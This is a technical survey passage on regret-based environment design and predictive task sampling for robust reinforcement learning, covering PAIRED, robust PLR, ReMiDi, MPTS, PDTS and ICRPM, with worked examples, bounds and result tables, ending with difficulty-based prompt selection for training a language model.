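In *unsupervised environment design*, an adversary can build entire tasks, such as mazes, instead of pushing the robot. An adversary rewarded for the policy's low returns can easily succeed by building unsolvable mazes.

In one maze, walls surround the goal completely. In another, the goal lies behind a detour, and the current policy finds it only sometimes.

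| | Walled-in goal | Goal behind a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy's current return | 0 | 0.3 |
| Adversary's reward, if it is the negative return | 0 | −0.3 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.6 |

The adversary earns more reward for the walled-in goal, so it will keep proposing it. The policy learns nothing there because every episode returns zero. TR-MAML had the same problem when its weights concentrated on a task whose loss could not fall.

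*Regret* is the best possible return on a task minus the policy's return on it. It is zero in the impossible maze and 0.6 in the one with the detour, so an adversary rewarded for regret proposes the second. Once the policy has mastered that maze, its regret there falls to zero and the adversary has to find another maze.

Regret also changes which policy counts as best. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two tasks. Policy A gets 0 on both tasks, while policy B gets 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A is better under the minimax objective, because its worst return is 0 and B's is −1. B is better under *minimax regret*, which minimises the largest regret, because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

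In a second example, one policy gets 75 on each of five tasks, while each of five others gets 100 on four tasks and fails the remaining one with a return of 0. If the tasks are equally likely, the others have the higher mean, 80. But the first policy is the minimax-regret choice, because its regret is 25 on every task and each of the others has a regret of 100 on one task. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that if some policy succeeds on every solvable task, every minimax-regret policy does too, provided that returns vary less among successes, and less among failures, than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

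### PAIRED: a second agent to estimate regret

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. DRATS used the highest return observed so far on each task, but a newly built maze has no such record. PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent to supply it. Three networks learn together. A *generator* designs the environment, the protagonist is the policy that the user wants, and the *antagonist* is on the generator's side. One round works as follows:

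1. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

In an unsolvable maze both agents get zero reward, so the generator does too. The reward also favours easy mazes over hard ones at first, because an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of at most $T$ steps gets $1-0.9\,M/T$. With $T=250$, the antagonist gets 0.93 for a path of 20 steps and 0.64 for one of 100. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the generator gets more reward for the one with the shorter path. It therefore tends to propose the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and harder ones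 as the protagonist improves.

The estimate can be too low or too high. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero even if a better agent would reach the goal. Luck can make the estimate too high. Suppose success in a task earns a return of 1 and depends on a fair coin, so that no policy can average more than 0.5. If both agents try the task four times, the antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so its best return averages 0.94. The protagonist's mean return averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44 on average, although the true regret is zero.

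### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing alone, and the generator and antagonist are playing a joint best response. This second condition means that those two could not do better by changing together. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. By a classical theorem, each side's equilibrium strategy in such a game minimises the worst that the other can do to it.

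An equilibrium without the second condition can be worthless. Suppose the generator proposes only the walled-in goal, and both agents have the same policy, which fails in every maze. The agents cannot improve, because the only maze they see is unsolvable. The generator cannot improve, because two identical agents get the same return in any maze. If the generator built the detour and the antagonist learned to solve it, both would gain, but neither gains by changing alone. Such an equilibrium guarantees only the weaker result that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which holds here because both fail in every maze.

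Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of either kind. Three networks trained by gradient steps may circle an equilibrium or move away from it, as the two numbers did in the linear-quadratic example.

### PAIRED's mazes and a correction

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a minimax generator, which is rewarded when the policy's return is low. They tested five trained policies per method, ten times each, in human-designed mazes. In a spiral labyrinth, the PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40% of trials, the minimax policies in 10% and the policies trained on random mazes in none. In a maze full of dead ends, the PAIRED policies succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable paths as training went on.

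The PAIRED experiments also included training a hopper against an adversary that applied torque to its joints. Both the minimax and PAIRED objectives worked while the adversary's strength was limited. After the limit was lifted, the minimax adversary drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training, but the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible. The hopper trained with PAIRED also coped better with altered mass and friction.

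*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the maze comparison was uneven, because the PAIRED generator could place 50 blocks while the random mazes had only 25. When both had 50, the policies trained on random mazes were better than PAIRED's, and after 500 million steps they solved almost all the test mazes. PAIRED also did worse on average when both had 25. At least part of its original lead therefore came from denser mazes.

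### Robust prioritised level replay: searching without a trained generator

Jiang and colleagues dropped the learned generator and went back to random search, but with a memory. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of tasks, called levels, on which the policy still seems to have something to learn, and returns to them. Their robust version repeats these steps:

1. Flip a coin.
2. On heads, draw a random new task and run the policy on it without updating the policy. Estimate its regret, and store the task if it scores higher than the least useful task in the store.
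3. On tails, draw a task from the store, with a preference for high regret. Run the policy, update it and revise the task's score.

In the maze experiments, the store held 4,000 tasks, and the regret estimate for each maze was the highest return so far on it minus the critic's predicted return. These estimates go out of date as the policy changes, so 30% of the replay probability depended on how long ago the policy last visited a task.

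Ordinary PLR also trains on the new random tasks. Leaving these updates out halves the training data, which sounds wasteful, but it follows from the theory. If a share $p$ of training uses tasks with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones, the policy at equilibrium has a worst-case regret within

$$2(1-p)\,(B^+-B^-)$$

of the lowest possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the largest and smallest returns. With $p=0.5$ and returns between 0 and 1 this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. In an example that Jiang and colleagues construct, a policy trained half on random tasks has a worst-case regret of almost 0.75, where 0.5 is achievable. With no updates on random tasks, the excess disappears.

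They tested the methods on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, where a full lap earns 1,000 points minus a small charge for time. Each result averages ten training runs:

| Training method | Mazes, mean return | Racing tracks, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 0.4 | 341 |
| Generator rewarded for low return | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
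| Ordinary PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

On the racing tracks, robust PLR clearly beat ordinary PLR with half as many policy updates. In the mazes, Jiang and colleagues report a significant advantage for robust PLR when both versions make the same number of updates. Robust PLR needs twice as many simulation steps to make that many updates, and the longer training raises its return to 0.7.

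PAIRED failed on the racing tracks because its generator exploited the difference between the two agents. It settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist eventually could not drive even the easy tracks of the original game. High estimated regret showed only that the agents performed differently, whether or not the protagonist could learn anything from the track. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED roughly level with the replay methods, partly by rewarding the generator and both agents for varied choices.

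How well random search works depends on how common useful tasks are. Over millions of episodes, a store can collect mazes that are rare in any one batch, but not mazes that the random generator almost never draws. Jiang and colleagues expect difficulties when tasks have many more parameters, and a learned generator would be most useful in those cases. Their theorem, like the one for PAIRED, applies only at equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches it.

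### When the largest regret cannot fall

Rewarding an adversary for regret discourages it from choosing tasks that no policy can solve, but it can still choose a set of tasks that no single policy can solve together. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses the example of a T-shaped maze in which the goal is at the left or the right end and the agent cannot see which. The agent gets 1 for reaching the correct end and −1 for reaching the other. If it knew where the goal was, it would always get 1. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is choose at random, for an average of 0. Its regret is therefore 1 in both versions of the maze, and no training can bring its worst-case regret below that.

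Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes with a maximum return of 0.9. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never finds the goal. The generator therefore keeps proposing T-mazes, where regret is 1, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. An agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none satisfy the minimax regret objective equally well, because both have a largest regret of 1.

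Beukman and colleagues solve the problem in stages. Their method first finds a minimax-regret policy and records which tasks the generator uses against it. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those tasks, removes the tasks, and minimises the largest regret over the rest by changing behaviour only in other situations. This repeats until no tasks remain. In the example, the agent's random choice in the T-maze stays fixed, and the second stage trains on ordinary mazes, which look different. Each stage leaves the regret on earlier tasks unchanged and cannot raise the largest regret on the remaining ones. The drawback is that on a task that looks like an earlier one, the agent must use the behaviour already fixed, even if another would do better.

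ReMiDi runs robust PLR with a sequence of stores and rejects tasks that the agent cannot tell apart from those in earlier stores. In one test, the agent must pick the one correct lever out of 64, and the stakes are ten times higher when it cannot see which lever is correct. Guessing in this hidden version has a regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret when the answer is visible is 2. Robust PLR trained almost only on the hidden version. It found the correct lever about once in 64 attempts on that version, which is as good as possible, but it also failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi did equally well on the hidden version and always pulled the correct lever when it could see it.

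In a robot experiment, the generator could choose between walking with disturbed motor commands and a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. On undisturbed walking, ReMiDi had a higher average return than robust PLR with each of four robots: 257 compared with −50 for the ant, 321 with −19 for the half-cheetah, 193 with 67 for the hopper, and 344 with 126 for a two-legged walker.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that training cannot reduce, and they gave the methods exact regret values. They concede that the problem has not been serious in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every task and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. But inaccurate estimates do not reliably prevent the problem. In the T-maze, the highest return so far is 1 and the predicted return is 0, so the estimate that robust PLR used for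 its mazes would give the full regret of 1. The rule from the million-environment Kinetix runs, which favoured tasks that the policy solves about half the time, would also keep choosing the T-maze, because no policy can solve it more than half the time.

ReMiDi requires checking whether a trajectory could have occurred on an earlier set of tasks. One can compute this exactly in small games and simulators, but for a robot with noisy sensors one would have to learn a model to estimate it. Like robust PLR, ReMiDi also uses part of its simulation to run the policy on new tasks only to measure how hard they are.

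## MPTS and PDTS: predicting which tasks are hard before running them

Robust PLR uses half of its rounds only to measure how hard new tasks are, and EPOpt discards most of the episodes it runs. MPTS (model predictive task sampling) replaces most of this measurement with prediction. A small network learns from losses on earlier tasks to predict which tasks the policy will do badly on, and the simulator runs only those predicted to go worst. The method first appeared in 2025, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*. PDTS (posterior and diversity synergized task sampling), which Qu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same predictor but can screen far more candidates.

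One update of MPTS works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ candidate tasks at random. A candidate is only a list of parameters, such as a mass and a target speed, so drawing one costs almost nothing.
2. Predict the policy's loss on each candidate, together with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Select the $B$ candidates with the highest scores.
4. Run the policy on these $B$ tasks and update it.
5. Train the predictor on the $B$ new pairs of task and loss.

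The first update has no past losses to learn from, so it uses random tasks.

### Predicting a loss from earlier losses

A task's loss changes as the policy learns, so the predictor in MPTS needs information about the current policy, which it gets from the latest batch of losses. An encoder network turns each pair of task and loss into a vector, averages the vectors and outputs a normal distribution over a *latent variable* $z$, a short summary of how well the policy currently does on different tasks. A decoder network takes $z$ and the parameters of any task and outputs a predicted loss. DiAMetR also used this kind of autoencoder, but to generate tasks.

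If $H_t$ is the batch of pairs at update $t$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid H_t)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(\ell_i\mid\tau_i,z)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid H_t)\,\|\,q(z\mid H_{t-1})\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's bell curve and $p$ the decoder's distribution over losses. The first term rewards accurate predictions for the tasks in the batch. The second keeps the new summary close to the previous one, so that a single noisy batch cannot change it too much.

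To score a candidate, MPTS draws several values of $z$ and calculates the mean $m(\tau)$ and standard deviation $s(\tau)$ of the resulting predictions. The score is

$$\gamma_0\,m(\tau)+\gamma_1\,s(\tau).$$

The second term favours tasks with uncertain predictions, which may be harder than predicted. Suppose task A has a predicted loss of 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and task B a predicted loss of 4.6 with an uncertainty of 1. With $\gamma_0=\gamma_1=1$, the scores are 5.5 and 5.6, so B ranks first. Lowering $\gamma_1$ to 0.5 changes the scores to 5.25 and 5.1, which puts A first. The user has to choose both weights. In a test with sine waves, Wang and colleagues found that putting more weight on uncertainty lowered the average error, but selecting by uncertainty alone gave worse results.

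### What an accurate ranking would achieve

If the predictor ranked every candidate correctly, the selected tasks would be the worst $B$ of $M$ random ones. Training would then target the worst $B/M$ of tasks, which is about 1.6% when $M=64B$. With a batch of 20, MPTS runs only 20 tasks per update, while an exact filter would have to run all 1,280 candidates to find the worst 20.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the ranking is inaccurate. Suppose that actual and predicted losses follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$. The selected tasks then lie on average only $\rho$ times as far above the mean loss as the truly worst ones. For $M=64B$ this gives:

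| Correlation between predicted and actual loss | Average loss of the selected tasks, in standard deviations above the mean | Equivalent to an exact filter that keeps the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 53% |

Wang and colleagues measured correlations between 0.4 and 0.8 for sine waves and around 0.4 for ErgoReacher, a simulated robot arm with eight varying parameters. On LunarLander, where only the main engine's strength varied, the correlation rose above 0.6 and later settled near 0.3. It tended to fall during training in the other experiments too. The researchers suspect that the selected tasks become too similar as the policy converges, which leaves the predictor with less varied data.

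Wang and colleagues calculated these figures within the selected batches, so the figures can't be matched directly to rows of the table. The tasks in such a batch have similar predicted losses, which lowers the correlation. At $M=64B$, a correlation of 0.8 over all candidates would appear as only about 0.4 within the batch. MPTS used smaller pools, so its correlations are probably understated less. A more serious problem is that a hard task with a low predicted loss never enters the batch, so correlations within the batch don't reflect that error.

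### Scarce data in the tail

The predictor has to be most accurate on the hardest tasks, but it may have the least data on them. Suppose a policy fails in a region that holds 0.01% of the tasks. With 20 random tasks per update, the predictor gets an average of one task from this region every 500 updates, and by then the policy has changed. The network may well fit this one high loss as noise.

Selecting hard tasks produces more data in regions with high predicted losses but none in regions that the predictor wrongly rates as easy. The uncertainty term should correct this by sending some training to those regions, but the predictor estimates its uncertainty from the same incomplete data.

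Prediction also requires that tasks with similar parameters have similar losses, an assumption that Qu and colleagues list among the limitations. The assumption is reasonable when tasks differ in the robot's mass, but less so when the robot stumbles only if its step frequency matches a resonance of the floor.

Even perfect predictions of the current losses can be out of date after the next policy update. Wang and colleagues prove that an update is likely to preserve the order of a set of losses if the learning rate is below a limit proportional to the smallest difference between any two of them. If 20 losses are spread at random between 0 and 1, the smallest difference averages 0.0025. For 1,280 losses it averages 0.0000006, so the permitted learning rate is about 4,000 times lower. The condition is stricter than necessary, since selection needs only the right $B$ tasks in any order, but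 the theorem gives little assurance for large pools.

A second theorem guarantees that training converges to a point where the average gradient is zero if selection errors distort the gradient only moderately, but that point need not minimise CVaR. Wang and colleagues call MPTS a "biased surrogate" for CVaR training and concede that its guarantees are weaker than those of an exact filter.

### MPTS with small pools

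MPTS needed much less computation than exact filtering and usually did at least as well. Wang and colleagues compared it over ten runs with several methods, including an exact filter that ran $2B$ tasks and trained on the worst half. On Walker2dVel, where a two-legged robot walks at a varying target speed, the filter took 35% longer than ordinary training, which optimizes average return. MPTS avoids running the extra tasks. It had the best returns on the worst 10% of tasks in most of the meta-reinforcement learning problems, but its average return was sometimes better and sometimes worse than with ordinary training.

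MPTS also improved few-shot image classification with CLIP, a pretrained model that links pictures and text. On six image collections, it raised accuracy on the worst 10% of tasks by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points compared with training for average performance, and it raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. MPTS increased training time and memory by about 1%, whereas the exact filter increased them by 33% and 61%.

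On LunarLander, both the exact filter and a version of group DRO had lower returns on the worst 10% of landings than training for the average did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequent training on tasks that no policy can solve. MPTS increasingly chose weak engines, but it had explored all engine strengths early on, and its return on the worst 10% was more than 20% higher than that of training for the average.

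### Why the highest-scoring tasks cluster

Enlarging the candidate pool to reach further into the tail takes almost no extra compute, but it can worsen the results. When Qu and colleagues increased the pool to $M=8B$ on Walker2dVel, MPTS's performance collapsed, and the sampled tasks were concentrated in a narrow range of speeds. Wang and colleagues also found that $M=8B$ worsened the results on sine waves.

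Qu and colleagues prove that such clustering is unavoidable if the predicted loss has a single peak. Let $p$ be the share of tasks in the region around the peak where the predicted loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. About $pM$ of the $M$ candidates fall inside this region, and each has a higher predicted loss than any candidate outside. If the region contains at least $B$ candidates, the entire batch comes from it. For a fixed $B$, this becomes practically certain as $M$ grows, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

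For example, suppose the region contains 5% of the tasks and $B=20$. A pool of 160 has only eight candidates in the region on average, so at least part of the batch usually comes from elsewhere. A pool of 1,280 has 64 on average, so all 20 selected tasks will almost certainly come from the region. If there is a second, slightly lower peak elsewhere, a large enough pool will leave it with no selected tasks.

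A better predictor would still select clustered tasks, because the tasks that are actually hardest also lie next to each other. Clustering is a problem because the policy then trains on nearly identical tasks and may get worse on the others, as in the earlier example where training on one extreme task moved the policy past the best compromise. The predictor receives no new losses from those other tasks, so it cannot detect the decline.

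How narrow the cluster is depends on the number of parameters. If the selected share $B/M$ forms a roughly cube-shaped region in $d$ dimensions, it covers about $(B/M)^{1/d}$ of the range of each parameter. The pool sizes that Qu and colleagues list for MPTS fit this pattern:

| Problem | Parameters | Pool used for MPTS | Share of each range covered | Share covered at M = 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
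| LunarLander | 1 | 2.5B | 40% | 1.6% |
| Pusher | 2 | 5B | 45% | 13% |
| ErgoReacher | 8 | 25B | 67% | 59% |

The worst 1.6% of tasks are almost the same task when tasks vary in one parameter, but they can differ a good deal when tasks vary in eight. MPTS therefore needs a different pool for each problem, and in meta-reinforcement learning it also mixes random tasks into the batch.

### PDTS: one random draw and a bonus for distance

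PDTS scores the candidates by drawing one value of $z$ and predicting all the losses from it, whereas MPTS averages over several values. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which DiAMetR used to choose among policies. The change removes the weights $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ and requires only one pass through the network. In the example with tasks A and B, PDTS would rank B above A in about 36% of updates if the two predictions varied independently, while MPTS would keep choosing the same task until its predictions changed.

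A single draw spreads the selection over successive updates. It does little within one update, because all the predictions share the same $z$ and the highest ones still tend to lie close together. PDTS therefore adds a bonus for distance and chooses the whole batch at once:

$$\max_{\text{batch of size }B}\;\sum_{i}\hat\ell_i+\gamma\sum_{i<j}\lVert\tau_i-\tau_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted loss on task $\tau_i$. (Counting each pair once only rescales $\gamma$.) Finding the best batch exactly is NP-hard, so PDTS uses an approximate algorithm. The user still has to choose $\gamma$, but Qu and colleagues could use the same pool size, $M=64B$, in nearly all their experiments.

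### Is this nearly worst-case training?

Qu and colleagues claim that PDTS achieves "nearly worst-case optimization" when the pool is large enough. In their proof, they note that $B/M$ approaches zero and that the distance bonus disturbs the selection of the worst tasks, but they do not bound this disturbance. A simple example shows that it can remain large for any pool.

Let a task be a number between 0 and 1, let its predicted loss equal that number, and suppose all predictions are correct. The batch contains 20 tasks. Squared distances reward extremes, so with a very large pool the best batch consists only of tasks near 0 and tasks near 1. With $k$ tasks at the easy end, the objective is

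$$(20-k)+\gamma\,k\,(20-k).$$

For $\gamma=0.1$ it is largest at $k=5$, so a quarter of the batch consists of the easiest tasks, and the average loss in the batch is 0.75 rather than 1. More candidates do not change this, since they only add tasks slightly closer to the two ends. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.05, all 20 tasks cluster at the hard end again.

The claim therefore does not generally hold for a fixed $\gamma$. PDTS is more accurately described as training on hard tasks that differ from one another, plus some easier ones. The easier tasks may be useful, as in DRATS and RoML, which also reserve part of their training for ordinary tasks. But their inclusion makes it misleading to equate $M=64B$ with training on the worst 1.6%.

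### PDTS on robots and landers

Qu and colleagues compared PDTS with four methods over seven random seeds. All five trained on the same number of tasks per update:

- training for the average,
- an exact filter that ran $2B$ tasks and kept the worst half,
- a version of group DRO that had no groups and gave larger weights to tasks with higher losses in the batch,
- MPTS.

The group DRO baseline was weak, at least in the meta-reinforcement learning tests. The setting used there gave a task only about 10% more weight than one whose return was 100 points higher, so training was close to ordinary averaging.

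PDTS had the best returns on the worst 10% of tasks in nearly every experiment. In meta-reinforcement learning, it beat every other method on these tasks by more than 15% in all problems except a half-cheetah with varying mass and target speed. Its average return was about the same as average training's. In domain randomisation, it beat average training on the worst 10% by more than 8% in all three problems, and by 73% on LunarLander. It also needed fewer steps to match average training's best average return, by a factor of 2.4 on Pusher, where an arm pushes a puck to a target, and 1.3 on LunarLander.

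These gains were smaller on ErgoReacher than on the other two problems. Qu and colleagues argue that clustering hurts MPTS most when there are few parameters, so PDTS has less to correct on ErgoReacher, which has eight.

They also tested the landers with engine strengths outside the training range of 4 to 20. PDTS lost the least return, particularly between 1 and 4, where landing was hardest. This is some evidence that practice with weak engines carries over to even weaker ones. Since difficulty on LunarLander depends only on engine strength and the weakest engines are the hardest, a comparison with a fixed sampler that favours weak engines would have shown how much of the gain requires a predictor.

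Two further problems used camera images. In one, a robot arm had to stand a peg upright under varying light, and in the other, a four-legged robot had to reach a varying goal. PDTS again had the highest success rate on the harder half of the tasks. Simulation with images is slow, so skipping tasks that training would discard saves more time.

The comparison with RoML used PEARL as the underlying algorithm. The table gives the return on the worst 5% of tasks with its standard error, first for a half-cheetah whose mass varies and then for one with several varying body properties:

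| Method | HalfCheetahMass | HalfCheetahBody |
|---|---|---|
| PDTS | 1,296 ± 41 | 993 ± 26 |
| MPTS | 1,209 ± 45 | 945 ± 26 |
| RoML | 1,197 ± 59 | 855 ± 35 |
| PEARL alone | 1,118 ± 51 | 847 ± 42 |

PDTS is clearly better than PEARL alone in both problems, and better than RoML when several properties vary. Its lead over MPTS is less certain, because the difference in each problem is only about 1.3 to 1.4 times its standard error. The same is true of its lead over RoML on HalfCheetahMass.

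Unlike RoML's samplers, a predictor can represent hard tasks at both ends of a range, or in two opposite combinations of mass and damping. This may explain why the predictive methods gained more when several properties varied, though two problems are too few to establish a pattern.

### Scoring tasks for an outdated policy

MPTS and PDTS both learn to predict task losses from the policy's losses before its latest update, then use the predictions to choose tasks for the updated policy. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error this delay causes.

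The delay matters only if an update changes some losses more than others. Suppose task A has a loss of 1.0 and task B a loss of 0.9, and training on A lowers these to 0.8 and 0.88. A predictor that reproduces the old losses still ranks A as harder, although B now has the higher loss. This error is likely to be systematic, because the policy usually improves most on the tasks it has just practised.

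Let $\hat\ell_t(\tau)$ be the predicted loss and $\ell_{t+1}(\tau)$ the actual loss after the update. With high probability, according to Wen and colleagues, the average error over tasks satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big|\hat\ell_t(\tau)-\ell_{t+1}(\tau)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}+\epsilon_{\text{data}}}\;+\;L\,\eta\,G.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the error of the best predictor the network could represent, and $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ is the error from learning on only $B$ pairs. The last term is the error from the delay. One update moves the policy's parameters by at most $\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ the largest gradient, and each unit of movement changes a loss by at most $L$. More data reduces $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ but not the error from the delay.

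The bound is more useful for identifying the sources of error than for estimating their size. With losses between 0 and 1, a batch of 20 tasks and 95% confidence, the data term alone adds at least 0.78, more than three-quarters of the possible range. The proof also treats the batch as a random sample of tasks, while MPTS selects hard ones.

### Looking one update ahead

Wen and colleagues fix this by training the predictor on pairs of successive batches. Given the tasks and losses from one update and a task from the next batch, the network is trained to predict the loss on that task. It learns how losses change after the policy has trained on a particular set of tasks. To select new tasks, it takes the latest batch as input and predicts their losses under the current policy. The data come from earlier training, so the method needs no additional episodes.

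The new predictor, ICRPM (in-context risk predictive model), is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. "In-context" means that its input includes the recent losses, so it doesn't have to store them in its parameters. Because one batch contains so few tasks, ICRPM also trains on the three most recent pairs of batches instead of only the latest pair, with weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 from newest to oldest.

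If the predictor captures the direction in which each loss is moving, up to an average error $\epsilon_{\text{IC}}$, the bound becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{IC}}+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\eta^2G^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes. With $\eta G=0.1$ and $L=\beta=1$, the old delay term is 0.1 and the new remainder 0.005. But the proof does not show that $\epsilon_{\text{IC}}$ is small. The network has to learn the direction of change from a few batches, so whether looking ahead helps is an empirical question.

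Wen and colleagues tested this on five problems with ten runs each. The table gives returns on the worst 10% of tasks with standard errors:

| Problem | Average training | Exact filter (worst half) | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −180.2 ± 6.4 |
| Walker2dVel | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −1.5 ± 7.2 |
| ReacherPos | −31.1 ± 5.4 | −26.5 ± 5.6 | −33.2 ± 8.0 | −27.8 ± 3.8 |
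| LunarLander | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 265.8 ± 2.1 |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 ± 1.4 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 75.7 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

ICRPM beat MPTS on all five, convincingly on LunarLander and by about two standard errors on ErgoReacher. The other three differences could be due to chance. On ReacherPos, where an arm must reach a varying position, the exact filter did slightly better than ICRPM.

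The table also shows that MPTS did slightly worse than average training on ReacherPos, although Wang and colleagues had reported gains of more than 20% on the worst 10% in all their meta-reinforcement learning problems. Percentages mean little on Walker2dVel, where returns are close to zero. On LunarLander, average training varied widely between runs, so the 73% gain that Qu and colleagues found for PDTS depends heavily on how badly the baseline did. In Wen and colleagues' runs, ICRPM beat the same kind of baseline by 43%.

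The gain seems to come mainly from looking ahead. In further tests on LunarLander, MPTS remained worse than ICRPM even when it also trained on several past batches, and ICRPM with a simpler network still beat MPTS. ICRPM also beat PDTS, with or without a diversity term, but only on this one problem. ICRPM's predicted ranking agreed better with the true ranking throughout training. On Walker2dVel, ICRPM took 8% longer than average training, compared with 7% for MPTS and 34% for the exact filter.

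### Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty

Predicting difficulty is also useful when training language models, because generating several long answers to a prompt takes a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 20,000 Countdown arithmetic problems. They used ICRPM to predict the model's success rate on each candidate prompt, then trained on the prompts with predicted rates closest to 50%.

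This target avoids prompts whose answers all get the same reward, since these give GRPO no gradient. With eight answers per prompt, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. This falls to 34% at a success rate of 5% and 8% at 1%, so selecting the worst prompts would leave most of the batch without a gradient.

ICRPM reached 55.7% accuracy on the harder of two test sets, compared with 51.1% for random prompt selection and 53.8% for GRESO, the best of three earlier selection methods. On the other set, the figures were 75.1%, 73.8% and 73.8%. Wen and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. MoPPS, another of the earlier methods, estimates each prompt's difficulty separately. ICRPM can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, which should help when the model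 rarely sees the same prompt twice.

The aim here is faster learning on average, and neither test measured performance on the worst prompts. A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts is unlikely to be selected while the pool contains enough problems that it solves about half the time. The harder problem enters training only if practice on other problems first raises the model's success rate on it, so the hardest problems may never be used.
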